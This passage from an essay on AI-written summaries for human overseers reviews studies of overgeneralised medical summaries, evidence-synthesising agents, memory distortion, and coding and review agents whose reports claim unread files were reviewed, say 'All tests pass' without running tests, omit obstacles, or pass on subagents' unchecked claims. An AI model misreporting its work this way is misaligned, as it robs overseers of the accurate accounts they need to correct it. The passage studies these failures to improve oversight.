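- The past tense becomes the present, so that what happened in one study sounds like a standing fact.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

Peters and Chin-Yee report a case in which the source concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, was better than a placebo at improving blood sugar control through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B described it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the placebo comparison and the time limit, and adding the word "safe".

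Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts contained at least one of these kinds of broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, first after a simple request and then after a request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
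| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the experiment, it raised the odds by a factor of 1.9, though the uncertainty is wide (1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this. Asking the models to work step by step made no clear difference. Setting them to choose words with the least randomness cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

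The full articles also had human summaries, written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. For example, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries had broad conclusions, compared with 20 of the abstracts. That is 3.25 times as many, but the odds ratio is 7.4.

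The criteria are strict, and some of the changes they flag are mild. One flagged summary changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about obesity surgery and cancer risk, but kept the restriction to adults with obesity. Few doctors would treat a patient differently because of that change. The dulaglutide result is much more worrying, but each counts once. Peters and Chin-Yee treat the Claude models as an exception because their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That is weak reassurance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since 40 of its 100 summaries had a broad conclusion, twice as many as the originals.

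The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. The difference between instructions may last longer. Asking for accuracy in general terms made results worse here, while Nguyen and Salim's instruction, which named the exact mistake to avoid, worked well. An equivalent instruction for scientific summaries would tell the model to keep the population, dose, duration and tense of each finding. Peters and Chin-Yee similarly recommend that developers add an instruction to use the past tense.

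### Agents that synthesise health evidence

Newer systems search the web, read many studies and write a conclusion, rather than just summarising one paper. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such conclusions match those of Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and state how certain the combined evidence is.

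Their main test used 268 reviews that appeared after the models' training data ended. A program turned each review's objectives into a question and blocked the agents from finding the review itself. A language model then split each answer into atomic claims and compared them with the review:

precision = (supported claims / all claims) × (1 − contradicted claims / all claims)

An answer with 20 claims, of which 12 are supported and 2 contradicted, has a precision of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of claims in the experts' conclusion that the answer covers, and F1 combines precision and recall.

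The best of the eight systems in the main test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an average F1 of 0.337. It reached 0.508 when it could find the Cochrane reviews, which means that much of its apparent skill came from finding an existing answer. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 without access to the reviews. The experts' own conclusions scored 0.95 under the same procedure.

True claims that the review doesn't mention count as unsupported, so low precision doesn't mean that most of the claims were false. Contradictions are more serious, and between 45% and 84% of the answers contained at least one, depending on the system. These figures depend heavily on the judge's accuracy, because a long answer gives it many chances to report a contradiction wrongly. If it did so for 3% of claims, 46% of flawless answers with 20 claims would appear to contain a contradiction. Two doctors who labelled a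 sample of claims agreed with each other only 69% of the time, and the judge agreed with them about as often.

The researchers' reading of 20 agent logs is better evidence of what goes wrong. In 18 of them, the agent failed when combining the evidence, for example by overstating the certainty of findings that were "very uncertain" or by inventing the size of an effect. Searching and choosing sources caused problems in only six, though those problems could lead to overly broad conclusions. More searching would therefore not fix most of the failures.

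Products that people already use have the same problem. Jung and colleagues asked three of them the 268 questions without blocking the reviews. At least one claim contradicted the review in 56% of answers from Google's AI Overviews, 59% from Google's AI Mode and 51% from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians.

Overstated certainty should be one of the easier faults to prevent. Cochrane conclusions already come with a certainty rating, so the agent only has to copy the rating along with the finding. When several studies disagree and nobody has rated the evidence, the agent has to judge the certainty itself and should tell the reader that it did.

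### Testing a model's own labels

None of these experiments had a model write a report and label its own sentences as stated, entailed or inferred. Hasan and colleagues and the KaBLE tests both supplied ready-made sentences. INLI came closer by labeling implied entailments separately, but another model had written those claims.

In a simple, direct test, the model would read a document, write a report and label each sentence as stated or inferred. People who had read the same document would then label the sentences without seeing the model's labels. The most harmful mistake is to present an inference as something the source states, and this would be hard to see from overall accuracy. Suppose a report has 100 sentences, 20 of them inferences. A model that labelled five of the inferences as stated and got everything else right would be 95% accurate, but it would have mislabelled a quarter of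 its inferences.

An evaluation should also count how often a model labels a statement as an inference when the source entails it. A model that labelled every sentence as an inference would never present an inference as fact, but readers couldn't use its labels to tell which claims the source entails. Training could easily produce this behaviour if a reward for faithfulness penalised unsupported claims but exempted labelled inferences. The model could then avoid the penalty by labelling doubtful claims instead of leaving them out.

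The grounds a model states for an inference need a separate test, and the method Deng and colleagues used for checkers would work here. Someone could delete the mention of the failed seal from the pump log and ask the model for a new report. If the model still named a failed seal as the probable cause, citing only the fall in pressure, the original inference did not rest on the grounds the model gave for it.

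## Summaries for overseers who have not read the evidence

An overseer may rely on a summary to approve an action, judge an experiment or accept an AI agent's work. Plausible additions are hard to catch because they match what the overseer would expect.

Claims that a summary adds to its source can also spread. Suppose a plant manager's monthly report cites a summary of the pump log and repeats its claim that a failed seal caused the pressure to fall. A checker that compares the report with the summary will rightly accept the claim, because the summary states it. Every later check can be correct in the same way, even though the log records no cause.

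*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) studies chains in which models write articles that draw on earlier generated articles. A specific false detail could affect the next article even if the earlier one had presented it only as one unresolved account, though the effect varied between facts and samples. Replacing such details with vague references did not remove all the errors, because models writing later articles could still reconstruct the false details from the rest of their material.

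### True sentences that mislead

A summary can also mislead without a single unsupported claim:

> The pump was inspected on 3 March. Two of the four valves were tested. On 4 March the pressure fell below 2 bar.

All three sentences are in the log, so a checker should accept each one. But the summary leaves out the failed seal, and the manager will probably send someone to look at the other two valves. The manager is misled because they reasonably assume that an inspection summary would mention any fault found. A checker that judges one claim at a time can't catch this omission, because none of the claims is false.

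A summary of an experiment or an agent's work can also be true but misleading. "The new seal held at 5 bar in three trials" is still true if the seal was tested ten times and failed in the other seven. "All remaining tests pass" is still true if a coding agent deleted the tests that failed.

A measure of support therefore needs a measure of coverage beside it. One way to build one is to list the facts in the source that matter to a decision and give each a weight:

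coverage = weight of the listed facts that the summary states or entails / weight of all listed facts

For the decision to restart the pump, suppose the failed seal has a weight of 4, the fall in pressure 3, the partly tested valves 2 and the inspection date 1. The summary above has full support but only 60% coverage. A summary that gives all four facts and adds that the failed seal caused the fall in pressure has full coverage, but only four of its five claims are supported. Neither summary is good enough, and both scores are needed to detect both problems.

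How much each fact counts depends on the decision. Someone auditing the inspection schedule, for example, would care most about the date. Who writes the list of important facts, and when, also matters. If the model that writes the summary also writes the list, it can leave the same fact out of both.

### A collision missing from 19 of 20 summaries

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, measured coverage with a list of this kind. Their sources were two 25-second animated videos in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. The videos differ mainly in the road sign, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other.

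ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both clips five times. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts. Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors. On average they left out 51.6% of the 19 details the researchers had chosen in advance as central, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Twelve added material that was not in the clip, and one stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

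These figures come from two clips and one prompt, so they are not a general error rate for either model. They are even weaker evidence about summaries of documents. A model that leaves out a collision may have failed to detect it in the footage, or may have detected it and not reported it, and the summaries don't show which. A model that summarises the pump log doesn't have to detect the failure in footage, because the text it receives includes the words "the seal had failed".

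### Readers who had seen the event themselves

The second part of the research tested whether an error in a summary changes what people remember. *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian news report on faulty AI summaries and memory, gives the fullest account of the conditions. Of the 360 US adults who were recruited online and began the study, 331 finished, and 328 remained after attention checks.

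Each participant watched one clip and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. The summary named the right road sign for some participants and the wrong one for others. Some were told that an AI had written it, and others that a professional transcriber had. In fact, the researchers had made every version by editing the same ChatGPT summary, which they chose for its quality. Participants then answered 12 two-option questions about the clip.

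Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The odds of a correct answer were about six times as high after the accurate summary. Only roughly half of the 328 people read the misleading summary, so that group's shortfall from 50% could easily be chance, although SmarterArticles describes the result as worse than a coin toss. The 38.8-point gap between the groups combines the benefit of a correct reminder with the harm of a false one.

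The participants answered 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly, and 96.6% remembered that it was daytime, which the summary did not mention. So they had not simply forgotten the clip, and the summary misled them mostly about the detail it got wrong.

Telling people that a misleading summary came from an AI did not significantly improve their accuracy. Of those told that it came from an AI, 46.3% answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those told that it came from a person. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that the AI label offered "zero cognitive defense", which is slightly too strong because the experiment doesn't rule out a small effect. The experiment also found no significant link between people's accuracy and their trust in AI or how often they used chatbots.

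The researchers planted the error, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model's own mistakes have this effect. But the error was believable. Either sign would make sense at a junction, so nothing in the summary would have prompted a reader to question it.

An overseer who read the evidence last week is in much the same position as these participants, and would be wise to have it open when judging a summary. One who has never seen the evidence has no memory of it to distort, but also has nothing to compare the summary with.

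Earlier research suggests that misleading AI can also impair people's memory of written sources. The Deccan Herald reports on experiments by Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, in which people read a text and then either read a misleading AI summary of it or discussed it with a misleading chatbot. They retained less of the true information and were less confident in what they did remember.

Scepticism may not help much either. *First Impressions* (2026) gave people AI summaries alongside user reviews and found that the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. Some people were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. Warning these readers that AI can make mistakes would do little, because they already believed that and didn't notice the influence.

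### Agents that report on their own work

The overseer of an AI agent often reads a summary written by the agent. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents disclose unfinished work in such summaries in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a set of mathematical proofs. The files for each task fitted within every model's context window, so no model had to skip any for lack of space. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped the review.

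A program then checked the record of each run for which files had reached the agent. The test was lenient, since it counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file appeared in the record. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language model compared each agent's report with the list of untouched files and sorted the incomplete reviews into three groups. The table shows results for six models and the total for all 12.

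| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: falsely claimed a full review | Incomplete runs: did not disclose the gap | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
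| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falls into either of the first two groups, and 80.4% of the incomplete reports did. The two groups require different checks. A checker with access to the run's record could catch a false claim to have read everything, but most of Grok's misleading reports contained no such claim. Catching those would require measuring how much of the material was read.

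An overseer benefits more from knowing how far to trust a report that mentions no gap. Assuming that no report on a complete review mentioned a gap, 988 reports mentioned none, and 622 of those (63%) came from incomplete reviews.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, which gives a second way to measure coverage. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, but only 1.8% of the time when they had not. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Agents that admitted they had not reviewed everything missed 76.8%, but the admission gave their readers a reason to look further.

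These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. An agent that reviews three short files would probably do better.

Delegation did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs, agents that had to share the work with subagents more often touched every file. But when a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of reports were misleading, depending on the model. An agent that delegates is also an overseer who hasn't read the evidence, and Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

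Training is a likely cause of misleading reports. If a grader sees only the final report, an honest account of partial work may score lower than a false claim to have finished. OpenAI tried to correct this in o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were still misleading.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. On most of the company's other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated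 workplace tasks. A model's conduct can therefore improve while its reports become less complete, so developers need to test the two separately.

### Comparing a report with the action log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, looked at ordinary use instead of set tasks. They analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The software around an agent logs each action, such as reading a file or running a command, and the agent has no part in writing that log. They compared the log with the agent's final message in two ways:

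- *Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the message refers to.
- *Recoverability* is how well a model that sees only the message can reconstruct the log. The program sorts actions into six types and scores the reconstruction with F1, from 0 to 1.

On average, messages left out 90.6% of the actions, and recoverability was 0.20. These scores look poor mostly because the messages were short compared with the sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so four claims can cover no more than 7% of the actions. A reader who correctly inferred four actions and listed nothing else would score only 0.13 for recoverability.

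Both measures also give every action equal weight, so opening a file counts as much as deleting one. They show that these messages are far shorter than the logs, as any summary must be, but they don't show whether the agents left out anything important. The planted defects and the list of 19 central details are better measures for an overseer because someone decided beforehand what the summary had to contain.

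The unsupported claims are more worrying. Several agents reported a result without doing anything that could establish it. One wrote "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposed change for others to review) when it had only inspected existing work. These are also plausible additions, since an agent that has just fixed a bug has usually run the tests.

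A second model did poorly at catching agents' unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to judge claims that simple matching rules could not classify. In a sample of 99 of these claims, a person reading the logs found no support for 63, and the model had accepted 37 of those. The sample was not random, so it doesn't show how often agents make unsupported claims. A newer model might judge better, but anyone who uses one to check agents' reports should first compare its verdicts with a person's.

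The paper also finds that an agent's report resembles its plan more when the agent has departed from that plan. For example, an agent that planned to run the tests but didn't might still report that it had. But part of this pattern is built into the measure, which subtracts the report's similarity to the log from its similarity to the plan. If an agent carried out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the difference can't be positive. The correlation of 0.55 therefore overstates how much agents change their reports to fit their plans.

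None of these experiments had a different model write the summary from the log. A separate model would have no plan of its own to report in place of what the log shows, and its developers could train it on coverage without changing the agent. But it would still have to pick out the few important actions among dozens of trivial ones.

### Whether access to the evidence helps

Readers can check a claim only if they can find the evidence, and most chatbot answers make this difficult. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) covers 368,644 exchanges from 2023 to 2025 in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The chatbot appealed to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address.

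Users asked for supporting evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges. Expressed uncertainty in an answer was linked slightly more closely to requests for evidence than to disputes, and no other feature was clearly linked more closely to requests. The transcripts don't record clicks, so someone who opened a link and found good evidence looks the same as someone who believed the answer without checking. The study therefore can't show whether access to evidence makes readers more accurate.

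According to controlled experiments that Biswas and Lin cite, access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust in an answer even when they provide little support for it. This misplaced trust is a concern because many of the citations in Google's AI Overviews do not support the claims beside them.

Professional analysts have a stronger reason to check, because they can't report anything without knowing where it came from. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of writing summaries with GPT-3.5. In one, the model summarised the documents freely. In the other, a program first extracted the most important sentences and the model only rewrote them as a paragraph. Another program then found passages likely to support each summary sentence, and analysts judged whether they did.

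The rewritten extracts did better on news articles, reports of cyber attacks and posts about disasters. At least 74% of their sentences had full support for the first two, and 58.9% did for the disaster posts. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the program searched for support only within the extract, which was usually about five sentences long for the news articles, and showed analysts three of those sentences. Extraction also doesn't prevent omissions, since the model can't report a failed seal that the first program left out.

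Cyber security specialists were more likely than analysts without that background to judge that a passage fully supported a claim. A passage that satisfies an expert may therefore not satisfy the overseer.

B and colleagues did not measure whether the links saved time or improved decisions. They do quote research by Worledge and colleagues on the range from search engines, which quote sources, to language models, which write freely. Moving towards free writing raised perceived usefulness by up to 200%, but users took up to three times as long to verify cited information. These figures are extremes, not typical results. Still, an overseer with ten minutes to check a summary may get through far fewer claims if the model has combined several passages into each sentence.

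Giving overseers raw logs doesn't solve the problem either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe three user studies in which people found agents' action logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy, which is bad for oversight because a confident overseer is likely to stop looking sooner.

In a debate, two opponents choose which evidence the overseer sees. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people judge questions about stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could reveal short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter.

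In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a story. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations matched the story word for word. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for the same kinds of judges with neither a debate nor the story.

Verification proves only that a quotation is real, but an opponent in a debate can supply what the other side left out. If one debater blames the valves and quotes the line about the two that were tested, the other can quote the line about the seal. Debate therefore addresses omission more directly than citations do. However, these questions had two listed answers, one of them correct, and a plant manager rarely has such a list. The right answer about the pressure drop is that the log doesn't establish its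 cause, and two debaters who each have to defend a cause might never tell the manager that.

### Requirements for a summary

The table turns these findings into requirements for a summary that an overseer will act on.

| Requirement | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Every important claim links to a passage in the original record, not to an earlier summary. | B and colleagues tested whether passages support the sentences, but not whether readers then make fewer mistakes. |
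| A program lists which files or sections the writer opened and which it did not. | Smyth and colleagues built such a measure and showed that agents' own accounts are unreliable. They did not show the list to overseers. |
| The summary answers a fixed list of questions chosen for the decision. | Sim and colleagues used a fixed list to score summaries, but not to guide the writing. |
| The writer reports obstacles, skipped steps and unfinished work. | OpenAI found that instructions in Codex substantially reduced such omissions. |
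| A claim of success names the action that confirmed it. | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking claims that lack one, but have not tested it. |
| The writer labels inferences and gives their grounds. | The experiments with labels and probability words used ready-made sentences, not a model's own report. |
| Someone else looks for evidence that the writer left out. | Debate improved judges' accuracy on questions about stories, but not yet on logs or experiments. |

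The fixed list deserves testing first, because it is cheap and deals directly with omission. For the pump, it might produce this:

> The log records a failed seal (second sentence) and abnormal pressure, below 2 bar, on 4 March (fourth sentence). It records tests on two of the four valves and has no record of tests on the others. It records no repairs and no cause for the pressure drop.

A writer who has to fill in "Faults found" can't leave out the seal without writing something false, which a checker can detect. The heading for the cause also gives the model a place to write that the cause isn't in the log.

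No single passage can support an entry that reads "none recorded", because the entry is a claim about the whole log. A checker that looks for the best matching passage will find nothing for a correct entry, and could reject it as unsupported. It should search the full record for a repair or a stated cause, and accept the entry only if it finds neither. This search is slow in a log of thousands of lines, but an overseer who approves a restart because of "Faults found: none recorded" depends entirely on it having been done.

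The best test of any of these requirements would measure overseers' decisions. Researchers could take records for which experts agree on the right action, give some overseers the full records and others different kinds of summary, and compare their choices and how long they took. Some summaries should contain a planted causal claim and others should omit a decisive fact, because a format that protects against one error may not protect against the other.
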